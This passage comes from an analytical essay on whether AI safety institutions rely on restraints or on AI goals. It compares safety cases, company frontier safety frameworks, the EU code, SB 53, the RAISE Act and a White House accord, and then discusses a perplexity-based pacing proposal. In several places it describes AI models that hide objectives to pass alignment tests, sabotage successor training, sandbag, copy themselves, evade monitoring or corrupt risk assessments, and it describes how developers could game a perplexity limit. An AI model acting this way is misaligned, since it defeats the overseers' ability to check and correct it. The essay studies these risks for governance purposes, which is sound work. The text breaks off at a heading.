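Failures can still help rule out restraints for superhuman systems, since a restraint that cannot hold today's models would presumably not hold stronger ones. Suppose that every restraint good enough for a superhuman system also holds today's models, and that institutions keep only the restraints that have not failed. If half of the inadequate restraints fail today, a restraint's survival has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.5 = 2 and raises the chance that it is adequate from 50% to 67%. If only a tenth fail, the ratio is about 1.1 and the chance rises to 53%. Yudkowsky's account suggests a share closer to a tenth, since he expected measures that rely on the AI being fairly dim to work well for years.

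People might not be able to learn directly from a superhuman system's escape. *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs an argument by Roman Yampolskiy, a researcher pessimistic about controlling AI, that people can recover from mistakes in cybersecurity but get no second chance with an existential risk. This may be too strong, because an escaped system could do limited damage and people would learn a lot from it, but they can't plan on that outcome.

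Developers might reveal what they know by making costly commitments. If a company spends heavily on a restraint that nobody required, that is evidence it thinks the restraint works, provided that companies that doubted the restraint would be less willing to pay. Often they would be just as willing. A developer has good reason to protect its model weights from competitors whatever it believes about containing the AI, and it might hire a monitoring team for publicity. A promise to compensate anyone harmed by a failure is stronger evidence, because it is expensive mainly for a company whose restraint fails.

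Even that promise is evidence only about systems the developer has, perhaps including some it has not released. Nobody has inside knowledge of a superhuman system that does not exist yet, so a promise about one would show little more than the developer's confidence. It would also commit the developer to very little if the failure left nobody to claim what was promised.

### From weaker systems to stronger ones

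A restraint's success on a weaker system tests the goals-not-restraints doctrine only if the restraint would hold a stronger system for the same reason. A computer with no network hardware cannot send data over a network, however clever its software, though the software might persuade someone to carry the data out. But a monitor that reads an AI's output works only as long as it can recognise what the AI is doing. The doctrine's defenders and critics would both expect a monitor to succeed a thousand times against models less able than itself, so the likelihood ratio is again close to 1. A success against a model that clearly outmatched its monitor would be much stronger evidence.

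*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) rates sixteen arguments a developer might use to justify deploying an AI. It separately rates how soon someone could make each argument, how much confidence the argument could give, and how capable a system it could cover. To rate as strong on the last scale, an argument must apply to AIs whose output humans cannot consistently and reliably evaluate.

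Tests for dangerous capabilities did well on everything except that scale. Testers identify ways an AI could cause a catastrophe and design safer tasks to stand in for them, such as answering questions about biological weapons. They then train the AI on those tasks and see whether it still fails. If it fails even at much easier versions, Clymer and colleagues think this can be strong evidence of safety. But they rated the argument weak for very capable systems, because an AI that could do half of the economy's cognitive work would probably have some of the abilities the tests are meant to rule out.

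Arguments from restraints have a similar gap. A red team (people hired to attack the system) looks for the best strategies the AI could use against its restraints and shows that none succeeds. The argument requires the red team to be about as good at finding strategies as the AI. If the AI is superhuman in the sense used here, that premise is false unless the red team has help from something equally capable. Clymer and colleagues still rated monitoring among the best arguments overall, though none of the sixteen arguments got full marks on all three scales.

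The gap can appear well before anyone builds a superhuman system. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out that many applications depend on a model that another company maintains and can update, with the application's owner having no control over the changes. Evidence about the old version may no longer apply to the new one.

None of this is evidence that a restraint will fail, and an untested restraint might hold. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that success in one setting does not establish reliability in another, but also that gaps in testing do not show that an AI has a capability nobody has observed.

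### The same reasoning applied to goals

Even if adoption doesn't refute the doctrine, institutions' reluctance to rely on claims about an AI's goals doesn't support the conclusion that nobody can make those goals safe. A regulator that can't verify goals would probably decline to rely on a training method, and would be equally likely to decline whether or not the method reliably produced good goals. If the probability is 0.95 either way, the likelihood ratio is 1, so the refusal is no evidence about whether the method works.

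The doctrine's defenders can make their own version of the mistake. They would do so if they attributed every adoption of a restraint to bureaucratic convenience and took every rejection as proof that restraints do not work. Yudkowsky's essay on expected evidence gives an example of this reasoning from the witch trials. It cites Friedrich Spee von Langenfeld, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and wrote in 1631 that their accusers treated both fear and calm as proof of guilt.

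Experiments on AI systems' goals are better evidence than regulators' choices, but they also involve extrapolation. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) cites work by Langosco and colleagues in which trained agents pursued the wrong goals when conditions differed from training. The agents were narrow systems, and researchers dispute how far the results extend to language models.

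Good behaviour in tests is also weak evidence that an AI will behave well elsewhere. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that predicting a complex system's behaviour takes extensive evidence from many different situations, especially for properties like safety, where a few strong deviations may change the overall verdict. For example, if an AI behaved well in 9,999 situations and seized a power station in the next, it would be misleading to call it 99.99% safe.

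### Whether checkability is a technical merit

Defenders of restraints can reasonably answer much of this by saying that checkability is part of what makes a safety measure good, as well as a convenience for officials. Engineers would not call a bridge safe if nobody could work out what load it would bear. Buhl and colleagues describe a similar standard for safety cases, in which a system counts as unsafe until someone argues convincingly that it is safe. Under this standard, a claim about an AI's goals that nobody can verify does not justify confidence, even if it is true.

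Checkability is also a technical merit to the extent that checking makes a measure work better. For example, if an inspector finds that a monitor has stopped recording and the developer repairs it before an attack, the monitor prevents harm that it would otherwise have missed.

But the main argument is about how well people can know two claims, not how well two measures work. Clymer and colleagues compare an AI to a robber who might steal a diamond. The diamond could be safe because the robber is in jail or because the robber is honest. A visitor can inspect the jail but not the robber's character, so a visitor who has to leave a diamond nearby tonight should prefer the jail if it looks solid. The visitor has not learned that jails prevent more thefts than honesty does, and being unable to confirm an honest robber's honesty does not make the robber more likely to steal.

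An auditor can confirm that a restraint on an AI system is in place without showing that the system cannot get around it, just as checking that a door is locked does not show that a particular robber cannot pick the lock. For a superhuman system, the claim that it is safe because it is restrained is therefore as unverified as the claim that it is safe because its goals are good.

Neither restraints nor goals would yet meet Buhl and colleagues' own standard for a superhuman system. They say that a developer cannot make a safety case just by showing that it followed its safety framework. It must also explain why following the framework keeps the risk acceptable. They also say that nobody yet knows how to reliably assure the safety of future systems with more dangerous capabilities. A regulator who applied the presumption of danger evenly would have to refuse permission for a superhuman system,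 whether its developer relied on restraints or on goals, until someone could show that one of them would work.

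## What company policies, laws and the White House accord require

Claim A, that institutions mostly adopt restraints, is broadly right about the rules that governments and AI companies have written. But many of these restraints are meant to stop people from stealing or misusing the AI, not to control the AI itself. Most of the main documents also have provisions on the AI's goals or dispositions, though these tend to be vaguer.

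The table compares seven documents. Three are frontier safety frameworks, the policies in which developers describe the precautions they will take as their models gain dangerous capabilities. The entries for OpenAI and Google DeepMind describe the 2025 versions of their frameworks. Developers can voluntarily follow the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. The table covers only the code's chapter on safety and security. California passed SB 53 in September 2025, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December. Six AI companies signed the White House accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026.

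| Document | Restraints | Goals and dispositions | Evidence accepted | Who checks | What can follow a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 | Request filters, access controls, security for weights, logs of AI development | Alignment assessments; a published account of models' propensities | Risk Reports that argue from tests and precautions | Executives, board and trust; outside reviewers in some cases | Internal investigation; notice to the board |
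| OpenAI's framework | Security controls, jailbreak resistance, usage monitoring, vetted access | Aims for assurance against misaligned models | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Advisory group and board committee; outside security audits for some models | The board can reverse a decision |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Security levels tied to capabilities; possible safeguards against misuse | Exploratory thresholds for misalignment | Safety cases | Internal governance bodies; outside advice optional | No outside penalty under the policy itself |
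| EU Code of Practice | Safety and security precautions | Propensities, as part of the risk assessment | A framework and a report on each model | EU AI Office; outside evaluators in many cases | Fines under the AI Act |
| SB 53 | The developer's own published precautions | Reports of models that deceive developers to defeat controls | Published framework, transparency reports, incident reports | State officials; no compulsory audit | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
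| RAISE Act | The developer's own published precautions | Reports of incidents, including loss of control | Published framework, incident reports | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | Fines of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| White House accord | Controls on dangerous capabilities and unintended hacking | Monitoring of alignment | Assessments of whether the controls operate as intended | Internal team, outside auditor, board committee | No enforcement mechanism announced |

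### Restraints on people and restraints on the AI

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, sets four thresholds of capability or use that call for stronger precautions. Two of them concern chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower threshold if it could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a known weapon, and the higher threshold if it could replace the scarce experts needed to develop a new weapon. Almost all the planned precautions are directed at people. They include filters that block dangerous requests, a system for exempting trusted users from the filters, rewards for outsiders who find ways round the filters, and security for the model's weights.

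Under the other two thresholds, the AI itself is a possible adversary. One covers models with access to sensitive assets and enough independence and cunning that they could plausibly commit sabotage, making a later catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects this danger to appear first inside AI companies, where a model could interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety. The other covers models that could replace the company's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or that double the pace of AI progress. For this threshold, Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by insiders, "humans as well as AI systems themselves".

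The policy's change log shows why counting security rules can mislead. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed one of its security standards so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned in part that, with models able to automate AI research, the main danger was sabotage by the AI rather than theft of its weights.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind divide their attention in a similar way, judging by the policy quotations and scores in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). OpenAI's safeguards against misuse aim to resist jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its rules), detect harmful use, and limit access to vetted users. Google DeepMind ties dangerous capabilities to security levels defined by RAND, a research organisation. One reason it gives is that a thief with unrestricted access to such a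 model might use it to build still more powerful ones. But OpenAI also tracks several ways an AI might defeat its overseers, including copying itself, undermining safeguards, and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test).

The two state laws prescribe few specific restraints. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use only internally, and how they secure unreleased model weights. Developers largely choose their own precautions. The EU's code goes further, with separate commitments to safety precautions and to security, but it also lets developers choose their methods.

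### What the documents ask about goals

Anthropic supplies the clearest counterexample to claim A. For models capable of serious sabotage, its policy recommends that developers make a strong argument that the models will not commit it. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, the argument will probably need some combination of four things:

- compartments, restrictions and code review that limit the opportunities for sabotage;
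- tests showing that the models are unable to carry out irreversible sabotage;
- monitoring or restriction of what the models do inside the company;
- evidence that they "lack the propensity to deceive, manipulate, or sabotage users".

The recommendation is stronger for models that can automate AI research. A developer should argue that nobody has trained the models, deliberately or by accident, to have dangerous goals, or that they are unlikely for some other reason to cause a catastrophe on their own. Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter put the same question at the centre of AI safety.

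These passages bind Anthropic less than they might seem to. They appear in a column of recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following those recommendations unilaterally. The phrase "some combination" also allows a case built on monitoring and restrictions, with little or no evidence about goals. As long as the danger is only plausible, a developer may rely mainly on the models' limited abilities.

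Anthropic's plans for itself are more modest. It will publish Risk Reports every three to six months that describe its models' capabilities and propensities. For the research-automation threshold, it also plans systematic assessments of Claude's behaviour, using interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) and red teams that test whether the company's auditing methods can be fooled. Anthropic makes the recommendations a condition for going ahead mainly if it has, or will soon have, a model past that threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. In that case, it promises to delay development until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

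The policy also warns that, by the time models can automate research, AI may be doing much of the work behind the risk assessment and may be good enough at deception to corrupt it. This would weaken evidence about restraints as well as goals. For example, a log of everything that happens in the company is less useful if the AI that searches it might itself be misbehaving.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind partly assess misalignment risk by a model's capabilities rather than its goals. One of OpenAI's criteria for assurance against a misaligned model, quoted by Stelling and colleagues, is that the model "is not capable of carrying out tasks autonomously". Google DeepMind's similar criterion is that a model cannot reason effectively about how to pursue its goals while evading monitoring. The company calls its misalignment thresholds exploratory and sets no explicit standard of acceptable risk for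 them.

A claim that a model is too weak to cause harm belongs in a third group, separate from claims about its restraints or its goals. Sorting every rule into only those two groups would overstate how many rules favour restraints. Weakness is also the easiest of the three grounds for safety to lose, since a superhuman system is by definition no longer weak.

The laws address models' goals through risk assessment and incident reports. The EU's code requires every signatory to assess four risks: loss of control, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Its list of possible sources of risk includes propensities such as a model's misalignment with human intent or its resistance to having its goals modified. California's SB 53 requires developers to report a model that deceives them to subvert their controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to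 provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A requirement to report a disposition once it shows up in behaviour is much easier to enforce than a requirement to prove that it is absent.

### The accord's four layers

The White House accord is shorter and less exact than the company policies, although the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman, and the heads of xAI and Nvidia all signed it. Its formal title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". As described in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), each company must put four layers of controls and audits in place:

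1. Internal controls monitor the capabilities and alignment of models during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats. They must also ensure that models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls, monitoring and detection are operating as intended, and that the company fixes any problems.
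3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of whether they are operating as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the people who run the controls and from both sets of checkers, and sees that the company fixes what they find.

The six companies also agreed to meet regularly to write updated safety standards and best practices as models become more capable, webindia123 reported.

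The word "alignment" in the first layer counts against a simple version of claim A. Six rival companies and a president opposed to new AI legislation signed a document that treats a model's dispositions as something to monitor. The ban on unintended hacking also doesn't favour either strategy, since a developer could comply by training the model not to hack, isolating it, or doing both.

However, the internal team and the external auditor only have to establish that the monitoring operates as intended. This applies the second of the four questions about a restraint, whether it operates as described, to a test of goals. Suppose a company runs the same set of alignment tests on every model, keeps good records and follows up each failure. An auditor could truthfully report that the monitoring works as intended even if a model hiding its aims would pass every test. The updated standards could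 close this gap by requiring companies to show what their tests can detect.

The accord is also not enforceable in the sense that claim B needs. Duball reported that nobody had announced a way to enforce it, and that Trump praised the developers' "self-policing" while remarking how hard it is for outsiders to get into such complex models (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Londono (2026) called the accord a positive step towards self-regulation that leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered (*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*). The signatories wrote that it might make sense to turn the four layers into law over time.

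### Checks and penalties

Anthropic's policy provides for two kinds of outside check. In one, reviewers of a Risk Report judge its substance, including the strength of its reasoning, and say publicly where they disagree. They must have no financial interest in the company and must see a version with almost nothing removed. Anthropic requires this review only if its Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, or if the report covers a model past the research-automation threshold and the public version leaves out information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. The company calls this practice an experiment because no organisation has an established procedure for it.

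The other check is a third-party review, roughly once a year, of whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures. It covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". This is the easier of the two checks and the one done regularly, as we would expect from the economics of enforcement. If a staff member reports a breach and the company confirms it, Anthropic promises corrective action. It must notify the board if the breach poses a material risk to safety, but it can choose whether to tell the public.

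The policy has nonetheless moved away from easily checked rules. Its earlier versions listed controls for each level of danger. Anthropic came to see these lists as too rigid for future models and now prefers to describe the argument a developer should be able to make. It admits that people may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. An argument is harder for outsiders to check than a list of controls, so at least one institution has given up some checkability for flexibility. Claim B would not predict this, though a company writing its own rules needs checkability less than a regulator does.

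SB 53 gives the published frameworks some legal force. It allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation. Because developers write the frameworks they can be fined for violating, a promise to "consider" pausing is much safer to publish than a promise to pause. Anthropic addresses the law's requirements in a separate compliance document, so departing from its *Responsible Scaling Policy* would not necessarily break the law.

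New York's RAISE Act also relies on published frameworks, but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53 in ordinary cases. The EU has the strongest penalties. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (The Next Web, August 2026) reports that the European Commission can now evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market, and fine a provider 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

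### How precise the company promises are

If companies adopted restraints because outsiders can check them, their frameworks would probably describe those restraints in checkable terms. Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI tested something close to this by scoring the twelve frameworks that companies published after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul.

The researchers scored each company on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. Each score ran from 0% (not mentioned) to 100% (exemplary) and came with a quotation and the researchers' reasons. Saying that a company "may" do something scored lower than saying that it will. One researcher first scored three of the groups, another first scored governance,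 and two more reviewed all the scores.

The overall scores were low, with a median of 18%. Anthropic got 34%, OpenAI 33%, Google DeepMind 20% and Cohere 8%, the lowest score. A company that adopted the best existing provision for each criterion would have scored 54%, so the limits of what is currently possible don't fully explain the low scores.

The scores for precautions are the most relevant to claim A. Stelling and colleagues divided precautions into containment (security against a model's theft or escape), deployment measures (safeguards against misuse) and assurance processes (measures against loss of control).

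| Type of precaution | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Containment | 0% (xAI and Naver) | 74% (Amazon) |
| Deployment measures | 10% | 40% (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) |
| Assurance processes | 0% | 30% (OpenAI) |

Amazon devoted nearly three pages to its security and named its encryption standards. The median score on assurance was 6%, and companies mostly described research they hoped to do. This fits claim A, because the companies said far more about securing a model than about making it safe if it had bad goals. The comparison is imperfect because a company could also provide assurance by showing that a misaligned model lacks dangerous abilities or that the company's controls would stop it.

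The details are less favourable to claim B. No company scored above 10% for setting measurable targets for its deployment safeguards, such as a maximum rate of successful jailbreaks. None scored above 25% for showing that those safeguards would meet the company's own goals. Every company scored zero for promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators publish, and seven of the twelve scored zero for internal audit. An inspector might confirm that a company filters its model's output, but would have no published figure for judging whether the filter works well enough.

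Stelling and colleagues concluded that the frameworks are better suited to improving a company's own risk management than to holding it accountable. A developer may have adopted restraints because they were available, or because theft and misuse were its most immediate concerns, and kept the wording vague because breaking a precise promise has worse consequences. If so, the restraints are potentially checkable, but the developer did not choose them for that reason.

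The scores measure companies' written policies, not their actions. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, despite promising to share its evaluation results. They could not tell whether a process that sounds right on paper is any good, and they acknowledge that other assessors might score some passages differently. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy, before the rewrite of February 2026.

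### Demands that the evidence cannot meet

A regulator can also demand a safety property it cannot check and accept something easier to check in its place. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that this has become common. They listed 21 governance instruments, 17 of which they count as new national and international rules or guidelines since 2019. The other four are included for comparison, among them the companies' voluntary frameworks and SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed.

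For each one, they asked what it explicitly requires, what would have to be true of the model for the requirement to make sense, and what evidence it accepts. They then placed that evidence on a five-step scale of access. The lowest step is behavioural access, which means questioning a model and observing its answers. The higher steps are, in order, documents about the model, partial access to its internal workings, full access to its weights and training, and inspection by a state with special legal powers. They compared the result with the access that outside evaluators such as METR and the UK's AI Security Institute routinely had under voluntary agreements in 2024 and 2025.

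They coded an instrument green if evaluators could routinely verify what it called for, amber if evaluators could do so only partly or under special access arrangements, and red if it assumed access that evaluators did not have at any scale. Their full table has sixteen amber rows and three red ones: SB 53, the vetoed SB 1047, and the parts of the EU's AI Act on human oversight and conformity assessment. Singapore's guidelines and testing toolkit are part green and part amber, and a United Nations resolution has no colour. Their text mentions four red rows, apparently because they counted SB 1047 twice.

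Seth and Sankarapu use the term "audit gap" for the difference between the access that an instrument presumes and the access that evaluators have. The gap matters most for claims that a model lacks something, such as a hidden objective. A model that conceals an objective throughout a test gives the same answers as a model without one, so the answers are almost no evidence either way (a likelihood ratio of about 1). Seth and Sankarapu do not apply this criticism to narrower questions. Ordinary tests can show that a model has a certain ability or treats two groups of people differently.

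Article 14 of the AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to "correctly interpret" its output. It does not specify how accurate the interpretation must be or how to verify it. A developer could supply a picture showing which parts of the input most affected the answer. An official could easily confirm that the picture exists, and it would satisfy a permissive reading of the law, but it would not establish that anyone understands the system.

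Seth and Sankarapu attribute the pattern to an "incentive gradient". Companies want to deploy quickly, governments want their national industries to compete, and everyone finds simple measurements easier. These pressures have separate causes, but each favours behavioural tests over the harder task of examining a model's internal workings. Once one law accepts such tests as evidence, lawmakers will probably copy it in the next. Seth and Sankarapu offer this as a reason to expect the gap to last, but they don't claim to have proved that the pressures caused it.

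They coded the inventory themselves, and some of the coding is doubtful. They checked only four of the 21 rows against the original legal texts and relied on secondary sources and official summaries for the rest. They write that SB 53, one of the four, has no civil penalties, but the statute includes fines. Their definition of the gap also depends on the access that the accepted evidence assumes. They list the same access for SB 53 and for Article 55 of the AI Act, which covers the most powerful general-purpose models, but code one red and the other amber.

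In their worked example, Seth and Sankarapu coded SB 53 red because they think a meaningful report under the law would have to establish that a model has no hidden objectives and only limited potential for loss of control. The law asks developers to describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, but it does not explicitly ask them to establish either point. A developer can describe its methods honestly while admitting that it cannot rule out hidden objectives. Seth and Sankarapu accept that many of these rules may deliberately demand good process instead of proof about the model. If so, part of the audit gap comes from holding the laws to a standard that their drafters did not intend to set.

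SB 1047 also complicates claim B. According to Seth and Sankarapu, it would have required outside safety assessments and a way to shut models down, while SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure and incident reports. California therefore ended up with the bill that gives outsiders less opportunity to check a developer's claims, although it is still easy to prove that a report was late.

The inventory does not count restraints and goals separately, so we cannot tell from it which institutions favour. But together with the accord and Anthropic's policy, it suggests a better version of claim A. Institutions adopt many restraints, but they also accept claims about abilities and dispositions when a developer can attach something checkable, such as a test result, a completed report or an auditor's letter. Their preference for what they can check may therefore affect which evidence they accept more than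 whether they choose restraints or goals.

If a regulator accepts an alignment test because it is easy to repeat and record, that acceptance is little evidence that a superhuman system would have good goals, just as the adoption of an access limit is little evidence that the limit would contain such a system. Someone who believes that safety depends on an AI's goals rather than on restraints therefore could not cite the word "alignment" in the White House accord as a sign that institutions have found a way to verify goals.

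Singapore's toolkit, AI Verify, is an example of how to avoid treating a proxy as proof. Organisations that deploy AI systems test them for specified kinds of robustness and bias and fill in a questionnaire, and a third party can repeat the tests. Seth and Sankarapu rate it the best in their inventory because it mostly sticks to claims that such tests can support. It does this by leaving out hidden objectives, deception and the long-term stability of a model's goals.

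## Why the rules took this form, according to their authors and expert surveys

Claim B is that institutions adopt restraints because outsiders can check and enforce them. Several people who wrote or shaped the rules have explained their reasons. Their testimony is useful but not decisive, since people may give the most respectable of several reasons or remember a plan as tidier than it was. Their admissions that a rule went wrong deserve more weight, because people gain little by admitting mistakes.

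### Karnofsky's account of Anthropic's policy

The most detailed testimony is about Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which the company rewrote as version 3.0 on 24 February 2026. Holden Karnofsky led the rewrite, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. He published a long personal account of it the same day. In 2023 he had worked with the evaluation group METR to develop the idea of such policies and persuade companies to adopt them.

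Karnofsky gave three goals for the original policies:

- to make companies work urgently on protections, since it would embarrass them to miss a standard they had publicly linked to safety;
- to try out practices that governments might later require;
- to help people agree about the risks and what to do about them.

None of these goals is to give auditors something to check, though the first comes close, because a company is embarrassed only if somebody can see that it has fallen short. But Karnofsky recalled that the original targets came from abstract views about which protections would make the risk low. If so, the designers started from what would reduce the risk, and their problem was that some of the targets were unattainable.

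He thought the policy had worked best against jailbreaks that could help people make chemical or biological weapons. Building robust filters required help from many departments with other priorities, and a public goal gave those departments a common reason to cooperate. He believed Anthropic would not otherwise have made its models so resistant to these jailbreaks, though he was unsure whether the result had been worth the effort.

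The effect on security was more mixed. Anthropic concentrated on a handful of measures, especially limits on how fast data can leave its systems. Model weights are very large files, so these limits make them slow to steal. Karnofsky considered this a reasonable bet, but worried that the company had neglected the "unsexy" side of security, the many small improvements that protect against all sorts of attack. This resembles Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, in which rewarding one task draws effort away from others. The example is weaker support for claim B, because Karnofsky said the company chose these measures for their apparent importance or promise, and a prominent target can distort priorities even if no outsider inspects it. He also warned that staff who find a requirement unreasonable may work hard to meet its letter and ignore its spirit.

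People generally understood Anthropic's old policy to require protection against state-backed thieves once models reached the higher danger levels, which the company's leaders thought could well happen within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be ready in time without pausing development, potentially for years, or doing something nearly as drastic. Finding that a model had crossed the line would therefore have done the company great harm, and he admitted feeling enormous pressure to conclude that the models were not capable enough or that the protections were on track. He did not think Anthropic had actually made unreasonable judgements, but the rule's consequences had given the company a reason to distort the evidence that would trigger them.

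The evidence was also less clear than the designers had expected. In May 2025 Anthropic turned on stronger protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk from weapons was low. More than nine months later, after work that included a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A rule that depends on a single clear threshold is hard to enforce when experts can spend most of a year unable to tell whether a model has crossed it.

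### Objections to the revision

Version 3.0 dropped the implied promise to pause and added regular reports on risk, which Karnofsky expected to be more honest because a bad finding would no longer trigger a pause. Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, at first reacted rather negatively, but became more positive after concluding that it was better to admit real constraints than to retain a promise the company would not honour. They still objected that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to remove from its reports. They thought Anthropic could have promised a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or required the board to approve any model above a certain level of capability, both of which an outsider could check fairly easily.

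The blogger thezvi was much harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He argued that, for outsiders, the main purpose of the old levels was to force Anthropic to take an expensive precaution or admit that it hadn't. The new policy requires a "strong argument" that a model is safe, and he thought a company could always convince itself of one if enough was at stake. Even readers who trusted Anthropic to judge its own argument might not trust Meta or xAI to do the same. He conceded that giving a government an arbitrary veto over releases would be dangerous too. He wrote that until somebody finds a trustworthy judge, the requirement has to be more concrete to have any force.

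This is close to the economists' case for crude but enforceable rules, though he does not think such rules are enough. He expected all of Anthropic's plans to fail when they were most needed unless the company basically succeeded in giving the model good values. A person can therefore want checkable commitments from a developer and still believe that safety depends on the AI's goals.

### Perplexity as a speed limit

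A dispute in November and December 2026 shows people choosing a yardstick almost in real time. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree to limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. On a text of N tokens,

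loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token | the text before it)

and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. At a loss of 0.69 the perplexity is about 2, so the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) argues that AI's abilities come mostly from pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a very large body of text. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI's loss fell from about 0.99 with GPT-3.5 to about 0.76, when its models began solving open mathematical problems. Pachocki expected more transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. In a passage quoted in Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026), he asked developers not to cross a first limit until they reached a concrete milestone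 in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. He wanted the limit to use "some key metric we can track across labs".

That phrase supports claim B, since Pachocki wanted a number that rivals could compare. But he also chose perplexity because he thought better prediction was the main source of surprising new abilities, which is a reason to think the limit would work.

Companies' perplexity scores are not yet easy to compare. Davidmanheim pointed out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models find a word equally hard to predict, with a total loss of 3. If one splits the word into two tokens and the other into three, their losses per token are 1.5 and 1. The second model would appear closer to the limit although it predicts no better. Each company also measures its loss on its own private code, as the Rupture Brief notes, so outsiders cannot currently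 check the scores. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, thought a third party could fairly easily fix this by making a shared test set.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and welcomed work on shared measures, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), describes them and gives Kaplan's figures.

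A limit on pretraining loss would miss progress from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of general capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the less capable model first.

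Kaplan also argued that developers could game the measure with almost no downside by changing the training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. A limit on pretraining would also push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he thought might carry a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for this, and it has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Limiting the part of development that is easiest to measure could therefore make the rest more dangerous.

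Some estimates suggest that a cap on perplexity would miss much of the progress in AI capabilities. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov found that among reasoning models with downloadable weights and equal perplexity, capability scores still rose about 52% as fast as at the frontier of such models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same were true of the leading companies' models, which Ivanov called far from given, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. OpenAI's own history looks worse for the measure. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi (2026) pointed out that the company's published perplexity scores differ little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. He also quoted Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss, so there is no theory for choosing a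 safe limit.

Larsen and colleagues gave an extreme example of gaming a perplexity limit. A model trained never to produce the letter Z could be extremely capable, but its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite because it gives zero probability to a letter that occurs there. Auditors would easily catch this trick, but they might miss subtler ones or be unable to tell whether an unusual training method counted as cheating. Larsen and colleagues still considered perplexity harder to game than a promise to write a viable safety case, because it is a concrete number. They supported the limit, alongside other measures, provided a reasonable third party judged compliance.

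Kaplan also wanted developers to track the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These are closer to the dangers that concern him, and the ability to evade monitoring is probably harder to measure. Although both chief scientists work for competitors with a stake in the answer, they argued mostly about whether the measure reflects the danger, and neither thought it was enough for a measure to be easy to check.

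### Lawmakers, and a treaty to halt development

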